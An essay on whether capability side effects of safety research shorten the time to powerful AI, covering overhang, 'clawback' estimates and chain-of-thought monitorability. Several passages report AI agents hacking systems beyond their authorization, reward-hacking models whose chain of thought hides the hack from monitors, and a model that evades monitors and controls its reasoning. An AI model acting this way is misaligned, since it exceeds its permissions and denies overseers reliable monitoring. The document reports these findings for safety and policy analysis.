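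This is only a partial refutation. Christiano's forecast was about agents that take steps people would approve, but companies trained their models on outcomes instead. It is also still unknown how soon a more capable AutoGPT would have started to game its goals. But the history is strong evidence against the assumption that progress on agents would keep developers using readable designs.

The stakes rose as models improved. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents hacked the systems of a company that hosts AI models. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, call it arguably the most significant unsanctioned action by AI agents that any company has acknowledged. OpenAI later built a test around the same temptation, in which an agent gets a very hard or impossible hacking task and the answer is on a separate server it has no permission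 to attack. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time without production safeguards, and the newer Astra never did.

Astra's perfect score doesn't extend to every setting. The UK AI Security Institute tested it on simulated hacking challenges in which internet access appeared to be on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs. Explicit instructions to stay off the internet reduced this to 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, so it might behave differently in a real one.

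A more worrying possibility is that models learn to hack their rewards without writing anything suspicious. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, produced this effect deliberately. They trained pairs of models on the same prompts. One model in each pair got a reward for doing what the prompt asked, and the other got a reward for something else. There were three tasks:

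- The prompt set a word limit, but the flawed reward went to answers that exceeded it.
- The prompt asked for a fair comparison of two chatbot answers that people liked equally, but the flawed reward favored answers from Google's Gemini.
- The prompt asked for a correct program, but the flawed reward went to programs that passed some tests and failed others.

The models with flawed rewards hacked at least 93% of the time on the first two tasks and at least 59% of the time on programming. A second language model checked their reasoning for hacks and flagged only 18%. In the word-limit task, a model could write three times the permitted length while reasoning in its chain of thought about how to stay within the limit.

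One of the study's measures multiplies the share of badly trained models' answers that the monitor flags by the share of well-trained models' answers that it doesn't flag. A perfect monitor scores 1, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25 (0.5 × 0.5). The monitor averaged 0.17, worse than a coin flip, because it almost never flagged an answer.

These models were fairly small, and writing too many words takes no planning, so a model's decision to do it need not appear in its reasoning. A complicated fraud would be harder to carry out without reasoning about it. But nobody in this experiment trained the models to hide anything. An ordinary mistake in the reward was enough to make them do so, and developers make such mistakes regularly.

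Yan and Hewitt also found a partial remedy. They showed a language model examples that had earned high and low rewards, had it guess what the reward really favored, and put that guess in the prompt during further training. The models then began to mention what the reward really favored. Monitoring scores rose by 24 or 42 percentage points on average, depending on the measure.

### How much can people still read?

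Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a model might reveal its plans in its chain of thought. It may have a habit of thinking in text, which could change at any time, or it may be unable to do the task otherwise. The second reason arises because a transformer passes information through a fixed number of layers to produce each word. A calculation that needs more steps than that has to continue through the words already written, so some of the reasoning must appear in the text on sufficiently hard tasks. People can usually follow it because the model learned to use words from human writing.

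Written reasoning was for a while the best example of a capability gain steering developers toward a safer design. Companies trained models to write out their reasoning because it made them more capable, and this also gave safety teams a way to monitor them. Guan, Wang and colleagues report in *Monitoring Monitorability* that reading the chain of thought had proved effective for detecting misbehavior. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said that its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught the agents if it had been running. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) found that current models were typically monitorable on tasks that required written reasoning, but that this was not guaranteed to last.

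The safety benefit of chain-of-thought reasoning had weakened considerably by September 2026. OpenAI reported that Astra showed a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with its earlier models. Astra's reasoning was less likely to contain incriminating information, and the model could sometimes evade monitors when testers told it to. It could also do far more without a chain of thought. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the tasks it can handle this way may be about ten times longer than before, measured by how long they would take a person.

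Astra is also better at controlling what its chain of thought contains when asked. The news site Forkast reports scores of 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for Astra. OpenAI is still looking for the cause. It is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the content of the reasoning, and quite confident that changes to the architecture aren't responsible. It found that control over the chain of thought increased during reinforcement learning, along with the ability to work without one.

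This supports a point Habryka made later in his exchange about agents. Another participant argued that transformers were so bad at multi-step reasoning without text that internal reasoning couldn't replace written reasoning. Habryka replied that models need visible reasoning only for the hardest problems they can solve and learn to do the rest internally. On this view, each more capable generation starts doing some dangerous tasks without visible reasoning, even if developers keep the same architecture and leave the chain of thought alone.

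OpenAI found no sign that Astra encodes hidden reasoning in innocent-looking text, so the risk may be confined to tasks that it can do without written reasoning. Google DeepMind described its Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than earlier models but still legible, and Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models, according to Davies and Bearman's audit of the three companies. All three report a problem, but they use different tests, so the size of the decline in monitorability is hard to compare.

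OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than its predecessor. The company replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks, and its monitor flagged serious misbehavior in 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. If Astra does behave better, that may justify a less readable chain of thought. But a monitor that relies partly on the reasoning will also flag less when the reasoning reveals less. According to OpenAI, highly destructive actions are usually visible without the reasoning. Subtler behavior, such as deliberately doing poor safety research, is much harder to tell from an honest mistake.

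Readable reasoning therefore spread because it made models more capable, as the steering argument predicts. It protected people most while models depended on it. As models depend on it less, it protects people less, and developers have less commercial reason to keep it.

### Could developers have gone another way?

In its 2023 exchange with Christiano, Conjecture called large general language models one of the worse paradigms for safety. It would have preferred many small models, or systems that follow explicit symbolic rules. If such designs were feasible and safer, speeding up language models steered developers toward a less safe design, no matter how readable the models' reasoning was.

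One counterargument is that language models may have displaced something worse. Conjecture itself suggested one possibility, a single general system trained purely by reinforcement learning and without language. Such a system would not use human words that people could read, and it would not have learned habits from human writing. John Schulman's move from reinforcement learning to language models after GPT-3 is a small example of a researcher shifting to the safer approach.

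Christiano and Conjecture both preferred systems made of weaker components that handle understandable parts of a problem, but they disagreed about whether large language models led toward such systems or away from them. So far the field has added more and more reinforcement learning to large language models. This is probably safer than reinforcement learning without language, since the reasoning still starts out in words. It is less safe than the agents Christiano had in mind.

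It is harder to judge whether anyone could have prevented this. OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and other developers released reasoning models within a few months, and the gains were so large that a company without them would have fallen behind. That suggests incentives had more influence than any one group's research. Developers have had more freedom in smaller choices. For example, DeepSeek gave up some performance to make its model's text readable, and OpenAI has largely avoided grading its models' reasoning.

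The next such choice concerns latent reasoning, in which a model reasons in internal numbers without turning each step into words. Researchers had built prototypes by 2024. Davies and Bearman note that no company has confirmed using it in a frontier model, but they expect competitive pressure to adopt it because writing everything out in words is a bottleneck. Press reports have suggested that Astra's architecture allows more reasoning outside the text, but OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this.

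A new architecture doesn't necessarily make monitoring impossible. Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma produces text by refining it over many internal steps, which could hide a good deal of reasoning, but the post *Does DiffusionGemma do latent reasoning* supports earlier findings that the model remains highly monitorable. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) concludes that monitorability depends more on the structure of the task and access to the model's internals than on whether the reasoning is in words. If that holds for frontier models, losing readable text would be less serious than many researchers fear, provided outsiders get access to the internals.

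Astra's release led to a public argument between two people who had signed the 2025 warning with Korbak. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reported that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, was alarmed that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition math "entirely in its head". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, answered that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability" set off by confused reporting. He worried that rivals would give up readable reasoning if they believed OpenAI had already done so.

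A week after the release, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) set out measures that companies could disclose. One is opaque serial depth, roughly the longest chain of computation a model can perform without passing through readable text. Another compares how fast a model's abilities grow with and without a chain of thought, which would also help settle Christiano's bet about the widening gap. Redwood wants the reports to include unreleased prototypes, because a company can abandon a design more easily before it has built products on it.

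Disclosure doesn't remove the disadvantage of choosing the more readable design. OpenAI published Astra's poor monitorability results and released the model anyway. Davies and Bearman think each developer may hesitate to accept that disadvantage without some assurance that its competitors will accept it too. A capability gain could reduce the disadvantage if it improved readable reasoning and did little for the alternatives. Chain of thought didn't meet that condition, because reinforcement learning on outcomes benefited from it so much. A safety team hoping to steer the field would need to explain why its own method would be different.

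## Does faster progress now mean slower progress later?

A capability side effect may speed up progress now but slow it later, which would recover part of the lost time. When a safety team makes an easy improvement today, other developers can't make it later, when they have more money and people to look for it. Christiano relied on this in 2023 when he defended publishing research on language-model agents, and he also argued that agents are a safer design.

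### Three kinds of overhang

The unused room that makes up an overhang can consist of different things:

- Hardware: the world has many more AI chips than the leading systems use, so a developer could quickly train a larger model or run far more copies of an existing one.
- Spending: investors could afford much larger training runs than anyone is paying for.
- Techniques: researchers know a method but haven't applied it at full scale, as with chain of thought between 2020 and 2022.

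Christiano also meant improvements that nobody has found yet because few people are looking. In 2023 companies were spending billions of dollars on larger language models. If they were spending only millions on agents, he argued, a small extra investment could greatly improve performance, and that investment would come quickly once agents looked profitable.

Attempts to slow AI down can also create overhangs. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives several examples. Companies that agree not to train better base models will keep discovering methods they can't use yet. Companies that move chips away from research can move them back, and companies that delay releases will have stronger models than the public can use.

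### How a lead shrinks

In an invented example, researchers find one useful improvement to agents every month. A year from now, investment will double and they will find two a month. Today a safety team publishes one of these improvements ahead of schedule, which puts the field a month ahead. After investment doubles, researchers need only half a month to find an improvement, so being one improvement ahead is worth only half a month. The other half has come back, and the clawback is 0.5. In general,

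clawback = 1 − (rate of progress now ÷ rate of progress later)

The clawback is 0 if the later rate is the same as today's, and 0.9 if it is ten times as high. This works even if progress never slows down in absolute terms, as long as it speeds up less than it would have.

The result depends on what causes the later acceleration. The example assumes that investment doubles on a fixed date. If it instead doubles as soon as agents are good enough to attract it, which takes 12 improvements, the safety team's contribution also brings the doubling forward by a month. Every later milestone then arrives a full month early, and the clawback is zero. The clawback is also zero if AI becomes dangerous during the first year, before investment doubles.

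Clawback therefore requires progress to speed up later for reasons that the early gain doesn't affect. Christiano thought there were many such reasons. Companies take time to raise money, make chips, train staff and build products, and better AI speeds these up only somewhat. Some people had told him that momentum instead makes an acceleration now lead to more acceleration later. He thought the previous decade of AI favored his view, but admitted the question wasn't straightforward.

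### Christiano's estimates

Christiano guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow later progress by about half a day, and he was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days. Earlier in 2023, he had made a similar guess about progress in general, that making AI look a year more advanced would bring powerful AI about half a year closer. He didn't derive these figures from a formula.

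A method that makes progress 5% faster for a year puts the field about 18 days ahead. The clawback determines how many of those days are permanently lost:

| Clawback | Days permanently lost, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 9 |
| 0 | 18 |
| −0.5 | 27 |

The last row is possible because clawback can be negative. Christiano pointed out that clawback has to average zero over all kinds of progress. If everything that drives AI, including money, chips and ideas, happened one day earlier, powerful AI would arrive one day earlier, with no later slowdown to offset it. So if some kinds of progress are partly offset by slower progress later, others must bring powerful AI closer by more than they first appear to.

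He expected neglected areas to have positive clawback, because they can expand easily later, and areas with heavy investment to have negative clawback. He put software and investment specific to machine learning above zero, and improvements in the quantity and quality of computing hardware well below zero. A chip factory takes years to build, so a later rush of money can't quickly replace a missing one. If the factory already exists, the same money buys more chips.

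This favors safety research, because its side effects are mostly software methods, such as RLHF, process supervision and chain of thought, that a company can adopt without building anything physical. Christiano thought that lacking RLHF or chain of thought was a particularly bad reason for AI progress to be slow, because developers would fix the gap especially quickly later. But this partly repeats his claim that others would soon have invented RLHF. Anyone who has already shortened RLHF's head start for that reason would be double-counting if they subtracted the same days again as clawback.

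The argument is also weaker for RLHF's indirect effects. The method may have mattered mainly because ChatGPT attracted investment, and some of that money went into chips and data centers, where clawback may be negative.

A researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the history and future of AI, gave Christiano preliminary data from a comparison of two simple models of technological progress. In the first, the underlying trend depends only on time, so an unusually large advance does not change how advanced the field is later, and the clawback is 1. In the second, advances arrive at random and add up, so a large one leaves the field permanently ahead, and the clawback is 0. In AI and other technologies, large advances did not seem to affect the percentage rate of progress afterwards, which fits the second model.

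The researcher warned that the data set was small and probably incomplete, and that nobody had done rigorous statistics on it. It also consisted mostly of technologies that were still improving exponentially, so it offered little evidence about what happens when easy improvements run out. The researcher's best guess was a third account, in which advances come from a limited pool, though they still thought Christiano was probably right. Data that mix many kinds of advances also can't test Christiano's claim well, since he expects the average clawback to be zero.

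More recent evidence has a similar limitation. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models. So a very large software advance did not lead to a slowdown. But clawback is a comparison with what would otherwise have happened, and if companies had discovered how to train reasoning models two years later, with many more chips, the jump might have been larger. The finding does suggest that some techniques open up a new series of improvements instead of using up an old one, and those techniques should have low clawback.

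### Would AI catch up after a pause?

Nobody can observe how AI would have progressed without a particular capability gain, so much of the debate is instead about what would happen if developers stopped training larger models for a while. If they would quickly catch up after such a pause, then delays mostly don't last, and by the same reasoning speed-ups mostly don't either.

In *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, Robert M. doubts that AI capabilities would catch up after a pause. He generally presumes that indirect effects seldom outweigh direct ones, and delay is the direct effect of a pause while overhang is an indirect one. Someone who would rather gain one point of capability a year for ten years than gain all ten in the last year has to assume that the ten points would arrive at once. Robert M. thinks they wouldn't, because a pause would reduce demand for what goes into AI, so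 companies would order fewer chips, fund less research, build fewer tools and attract fewer recruits. Much of the missing work also has to happen in sequence, so it could take nearly as long after a pause as it would have without one.

He adds that people who worry about overhang usually want more time with nearly dangerous systems, and he thinks they expect that final period to last a couple of years at most. The world would lose much of that period only if it used up the overhang within months.

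A commenter replied that computing power for a training run could jump 32,000-fold after a three-year pause. The estimate multiplies three factors:

- Hardware improves 64-fold. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card was four times as good as its predecessor at running models, and the commenter expected three more generations during the pause (4 × 4 × 4).
- Algorithms improve at least as fast as hardware, which gives another 64.
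- Companies become willing to spend twice as much each year, which gives 8.

The hardware factor is too high. Nvidia released the 3090 in 2020, the 4090 in 2022 and the 5090 in 2025, so three generations take six years or more. A fourfold gain every two years is an eightfold gain over three years. If algorithms improve only that much, the total is 8 × 8 × 8 = 512.

A 512-fold jump would still be very sudden. But without a pause, developers would have had the same chips, algorithms and money after three years, and would already have been using them, so even a complete rebound would only return them to where they would have been. The estimate therefore supports a clawback of at most 1, and any lasting damage to chip production or research would make the clawback smaller.

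Robert M. asked whether Nvidia plans production without considering what AI companies expect to buy. The commenter answered that Nvidia also sells graphics cards for video games and that demand for running existing models would keep growing. Another participant thought Robert M. was right about a halt to all AI research, but that a ban on only the largest training runs would leave about 90% of the overhang problem. This distinction seems the best way to reconcile the two sides, and it matters for safety research. A team that withholds one method interferes with the field much less than even a limited ban would. Chip orders, hiring and all other research continue as before, so Robert M.'s main objection hardly applies.

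In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that a cap on training compute leads to faster progress later only if the cap ends suddenly or developers evade it, and only if progress can then largely catch up. He doubts that it could catch up fully, because a training run of 10²⁸ operations goes better if the same company did one of 10²⁷ a year earlier. AI progress also brings in revenue, talent, data and better research tools, which speed up further progress, and a company that pauses loses some of these.

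Stein-Perlman also thinks overhang clearly isn't a problem when people merely slow the spread of ideas, but Christiano's argument implies that it can be. They may be thinking of different kinds of ideas. More money doesn't guarantee that anyone will have a difficult insight, but chain of thought was easy enough for several groups to find independently.

The dispute became practical in November 2026, when OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for shared safety standards based partly on pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. Under his proposal, developers would commit not to go below certain loss levels until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough.

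Larsen and colleagues expect such a limit to build up an overhang of unused techniques. A company could use them to catch up quickly, perhaps to near the original trend, if it broke the limit or the limit ended. Someone could also steal the techniques in the meantime. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal. They argue that an overhang does net harm only if the faster progress later outweighs the time gained, and that a limit that developers relax gradually might never release the overhang all at once. They would prefer to restrict research on pretraining algorithms as well.

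*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports a related warning from Anthropic that developers under a pretraining limit could spend the time finding better ways to train, and would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his announcement, and one commenter there wondered whether the company would simply use the time and compute for later stages of training. If the next model comes out less than six weeks late, Anthropic will have made up some of the delay, but outsiders would need to know the original schedule to tell.

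### When spending reaches its ceiling

Whether early spending slows later progress depends on developers reaching a limit on what they will spend, as Gloor (2023) explains in *Why I'm in favor of immediate action in compute governance*. During what he calls the ramp-up, training runs grow both because developers spend more and because computing gets cheaper. Eventually the leading developer reaches its limit, and training runs can then grow only as fast as computing gets cheaper, apart from a small contribution from economic growth.

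Suppose a company pays today for a training run that it would otherwise have paid for in two years. If transformative AI arrives after spending has reached its ceiling, the early run makes little difference to the arrival date, because the ceiling is the same either way. If transformative AI arrives while spending is still rising, the larger run makes it arrive sooner. Gloor thinks that relying on the first case requires more confidence in long timelines than anyone should have.

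To illustrate how faster early progress could reduce risk, Christiano imagined that a larger research community had trained GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million, using more and worse computers. Further scaling would soon have become prohibitively expensive, so later progress would have been slower and easier to regulate. He thought this would have reduced risk. By 2023, he thought faster progress was probably harmful on balance, partly because the field was already on course to scale up enormously.

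Spending had not reached its ceiling by late 2026. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's compute spending was growing about threefold a year. Such growth can't continue for long. Starting from $40 billion a year, three more years of fourfold growth would take Anthropic past $2.5 trillion a year (40 × 4³ = 2,560). By Gloor's condition, extra spending today loses little time if transformative AI arrives well into the 2030s, but the lost time is never regained if it arrives in the next few years.

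Individual training runs also have room to grow. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each to train, and many took far fewer (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). This suggests that better software accounts for much of the recent progress, and that more spending could still add a good deal of further progress.

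Early spending can also give time back because each increase in computing power takes longer than the one before. Epoch AI estimates that every tenfold increase adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using the result:

| A developer's investment in compute | Main obstacle | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | 6 months |
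| $3 billion | Building a data center | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Building a very large data center or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building an advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

A company that buys every available chip gets a quick boost, but then has to wait for new data centers and eventually new factories. If it had delayed the purchase, it could still have gotten the boost later. This reasoning fails if the early purchases also persuade chipmakers to start building factories sooner.

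Both effects have appeared since ChatGPT's release. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter surged in 2023 and has grown more slowly since 2024, by about 2.5-fold a year, according to You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. One would expect this pattern if buyers took the quick steps first.

But 2.5-fold a year is still extremely fast for a manufacturing industry, and demand for AI is the obvious explanation. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for running models appears to be growing much faster than the supply of chips to run them. Producers have responded, and *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Broadcom doubled the computing power of its shipments of TPUs, a type of AI chip, in a single quarter. Video games, which Robert M.'s critic offered as a separate source of demand, can't explain growth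 this fast.

Nobody knows how many of these chips would exist if ChatGPT had come out a year later, but AI progress clearly helped create new hardware instead of just using up a fixed supply. To the extent that safety research contributed to the boom, that part of its side effect probably had negative clawback. This effect may still be growing, because a chipmaker that decided in 2023 to build a factory might not open it until 2027 or 2028.

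Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that building superhuman AI with current methods would probably kill everyone. In *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, they recall that in 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave hardware overhang as a reason to move quickly, and then rushed to build far more hardware. Altman's conduct doesn't refute the argument, but anyone who believed it would have wanted to limit the supply of chips.

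### What is left for AI to use up

Some people who want faster progress now worry less about when powerful AI arrives than about how abruptly capabilities would rise during what is often called takeoff, the period once AI can do most research itself. Riché built a simple model of this in *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*. In the model, capability is the sum of three quantities on a logarithmic scale: money spent on training, computing power per dollar, and capability per unit of computing power (software efficiency). Takeoff begins when the sum reaches a fixed threshold, after which AI systems rapidly use up whatever room for growth is left in all three.

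Because the threshold is fixed, a world that reaches it by spending more has made fewer software improvements and has more left to make. Software is also what AI researchers can improve fastest, since they don't have to wait for factories. When Riché made spending grow three times as fast before takeoff, the maximum speed of takeoff rose from 25.5 to 28 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year.

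Another effect made the difference much larger. The computer that trains an AI can run many copies of it afterwards, and a bigger computer can run more. In the model, 100 times as much spending allows 10 times as many copies, which do about 3 times as much research. With this effect included, faster spending raised the maximum speed from 24 to 52 orders of magnitude a year. Spending early makes no difference to takeoff speed if spending would reach its ceiling before takeoff anyway, so the model's result depends on the same condition as Gloor's argument.

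Software has the opposite effect, because improvements made before takeoff leave fewer to make afterwards. Riché came to think that work on software efficiency, especially scaffolding for agents, could be net positive. Elaborate scaffolding might make it possible to run 10 expensive AI researchers in 2029, which could be safer than suddenly being able to run 10,000 cheap ones in 2030.

The exact numbers mean little because Riché chose some arbitrarily, set others so that takeoff would begin around 2040, and left out the human safety research that an earlier takeoff would cut short. A commenter objected that the model treats the room for extra spending as fixed, when it grows with chip production. If so, spending early would leave that room less time to grow, which favors spending early. This argument is weaker if early spending itself makes chip production grow.

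Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that early progress can prevent a sudden jump. Even if the first very capable AI needed a large share of the world's computing power, it might discover algorithms and chip designs that soon allowed a thousand smarter systems to think much faster than humans do. They see a lot of room for such improvements because a modern data center uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person uses about as much as a large light bulb. If training takes most of the hardware, finishing it frees that hardware to run many copies of the AI, the effect Riché found so powerful.

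If software can still improve that much, a safety team's method uses up a negligible share of the possible gains, and takeoff will be about as abrupt as before. This is a strong objection to the hope that the method will make takeoff gentler. It is a weaker objection to Christiano's claim about lost days, which requires only that developers would later have found the same improvement much faster.

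### OpenAI's stall and rebound

OpenAI may have run something like a natural experiment on overhang. Along with his proposal, Pachocki published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on code kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed 13 of these models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, published by the AI evaluation group METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

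Progress in pretraining nearly stopped in the first period. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 was little better at predicting text than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later stages of training. For example, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but Lorica notes that they scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities.

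The pseudonymous writer gw thinks the acceleration is mostly a released overhang. According to *gw's Shortform* (2026), OpenAI tried and failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the methods it had accumulated, and then scaled up quickly with computing power it hadn't been using. gw doesn't insist on this explanation but treats it as the default.

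If gw is right, both of Stein-Perlman's conditions held. The obstacle disappeared suddenly, and OpenAI had the methods and chips to make much of the progress it had missed. Robert M.'s objection didn't apply, because the rest of the industry had kept growing. If a safety team had solved OpenAI's pretraining problem in 2024, the company would have had two years of steadier gains and a smaller jump in 2026. The episode would then be good evidence of a high clawback for techniques.

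The same curve could also mean that AI has begun to speed up AI research. Pachocki expects that AI might help produce a burst of new training methods as early as 2027. If AI is speeding up research, the acceleration depends on how capable AI already is, as in the example where better agents attract their own investment. An early capability gain would then bring the acceleration forward too, and slower progress later would make up for little or none of the lost time.

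If the cause is a backlog, loss should fall more slowly again once the backlog runs out, whereas a feedback loop should keep it falling quickly. Nine months is too short to tell which is happening. Anthropic's data may help, since gw's explanation is specific to OpenAI. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes Anthropic's own loss curve, and 机器之心 reports that the curve shows a large drop for an unreleased model from November. If Anthropic had no comparable stall, a backlog at OpenAI can't be the whole explanation.

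The acceleration may also be smaller than it looks. Mowshowitz mentions a worry that the curve's shape is an artifact of how OpenAI measured it, though he doubts this. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR has noted that two broader capability indexes show no such break in trend. METR tentatively attributes the discrepancy to differences in how much models gain from writing longer answers. But Bogaart and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher on Epoch AI's index than the earlier trend for reasoning models predicted.

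Whatever caused this particular jump, AI is doing a growing share of AI research, and that should lower the clawback, the part of a speed-up that slower progress later cancels out. When Christiano made his estimate, progress depended mostly on how fast people could raise money, make chips and train researchers, so it was reasonable to expect a good part of a speed-up to be cancelled out. The more progress depends on AI's own abilities, the less cancellation a safety team should expect, especially if its method makes models better at research.

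## Is time worth more once AI is visibly powerful?

Unless the clawback is complete, a speed-up still makes powerful AI arrive sooner. To defend a speed-up, Christiano must therefore also assume that a month spent with powerful AI systems does more for safety than a month spent waiting for them. If that is true, giving up a year before powerful AI arrives for an extra half a year with it can be a fair trade.

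### The break-even rule

Let c be the clawback, and let r be the value of a year of later time, measured in present years. Speeding up AI by one year costs one present year. Slower progress then returns c years later on, and each of those is worth r present years. So, in present years,

net effect = rc − 1

The speed-up breaks even when r = 1/c.

| Clawback (c) | Value of later time (r) | Net effect of a one-year speed-up | r needed to break even |
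|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 | −0.5 years | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2 | +0.8 years | 1.1 |

The middle row is a hypothetical example Christiano gave in February 2023. In it, dangerous AI is ten years away, and researchers will have systems that closely resemble it only in the last two years. A speed-up removes one of the eight early years and adds half a year to the late period, leaving 7 early years and 2.5 late ones, or 9.5 in all. If a late year is worth twice as much as an early one, the total value is 8 + 2 × 2 = 12 without the speed-up and 7 + 2 × 2.5 = 12 with it.

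With r at 2, Christiano's range of clawbacks (0 to 0.9) gives results from a loss of one year to a gain of 0.8 years, so his estimates don't settle whether a speed-up helps. If the clawback is zero or negative, a speed-up is a net loss at any value of r.

The value of the regained time also depends on when it comes. Months regained while AI is still far from dangerous are worth little more than the months lost.

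### Why later time might be worth more

Christiano gave two main reasons for putting r above 1. He expected that as AI becomes risky, far more people would work on the risks, and that they would study real failures in systems much closer to the ones that matter. He guessed that an extra day with very powerful AI was about twice as good for technical research as a day in 2023, and in many cases much better. He also thought most of the safety community's work was at least ten times less valuable than work done closer to catastrophe, though he put the average ratio lower.

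His other reason was that governments respond to what AI can visibly do. He thought one extra day for policy in 2023 was far better than two extra days a few years earlier, and he expected the value of a day to double several more times. Two more doublings would make r equal to 4, enough to break even with a clawback of only 0.25.

Christiano considered the objection that useful policy research comes mainly from altruists, who would do it whether or not AI looked dangerous. He didn't find this plausible, because policy research had grown and improved.

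The LessWrong post *Slowing AI* adds that a company can accept the alignment tax on a critical model only once that model exists. Researchers will also have a better idea by then of which designs to prepare for. But more people will be competing for influence, and the world may be changing too fast for anyone to plan well. Many of the advantages also depend on people realizing that they are near the end. The post concludes that late time is, roughly speaking, more valuable, but that how much more is unclear even for particular goals. Values of r such as 2 or 10 are therefore guesses.

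A formal model by Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives the value of later time a more definite shape. He expects a "safety windfall" when researchers can finally work on the actual system instead of its predecessors:

| Period | Length | Speed of safety progress |
|---|---|---|
| Before AGI | 0 to 20 years, depending on the scenario | Moderate |
| Just after AGI becomes possible | Weeks to months | Very fast |
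| Next | About a year | Fast |
| Next | Several years | About the same as before AGI |
| After that | Indefinite | Very slow |

Bostrom assumed these rates, so they show what would follow if late time were worth more, not that it is. The value of r is high for about a year and then falls back to about 1, because by then researchers have solved the easier problems. A speed-up helps only if the time it returns falls in that period.

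In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to reach AGI sooner than expected and then pause briefly before deploying it. In one scenario where AGI would arrive in 5 years by default, the best time to deploy it is 1.3 years from now, including the pause.

This supports capability side effects less than it seems to. Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today, many of whom will die of age or disease while they wait for the medicine that superintelligence might provide. Those deaths are part of the reason his model favors hurrying, and they have nothing to do with safety research. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, calls it a glaring omission to ignore future people when the risk is to humanity's entire future. He also thinks Bostrom's annual death rate of 2.5% is too high, since about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people, or 0.75%, die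 each year. He estimates that waiting is worthwhile as long as each year lowers the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, which he thinks is easy to achieve for at least a few years.

Bostrom's model also assumes that whoever speeds up the early period can choose to pause at the end. A safety team that publishes a useful training method cannot control what developers do years later.

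AI systems will probably do much of the safety research themselves near the end, which seems to make late time even more valuable. Christiano thought this consideration cancels out, because the same systems will also do capability research, making it harder to get time back. Suppose AI labor raises r from 2 to 8 but cuts the clawback c from 0.5 to 0.125. Then rc is 1 in both cases, and the speed-up still only breaks even.

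### The turning point around GPT-3

In February 2023 Christiano wrote that faster AI progress had probably switched from net positive to net negative around the time of GPT-3, in 2020. He thought the world would probably have been better off if someone had built GPT-3 in 2010. AI might have reached its 2023 level by about 2018, but further scaling would then have been slower. People would have had more time to respond and done more good safety research.

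The break-even rule helps explain why the answer could change. In 2010 the field was small and about to grow enormously, so the clawback was high. A year of waiting was worth little, since safety researchers had almost nothing relevant to study. By 2023 companies were investing billions and researchers had useful models to work with, so both c and r were lower.

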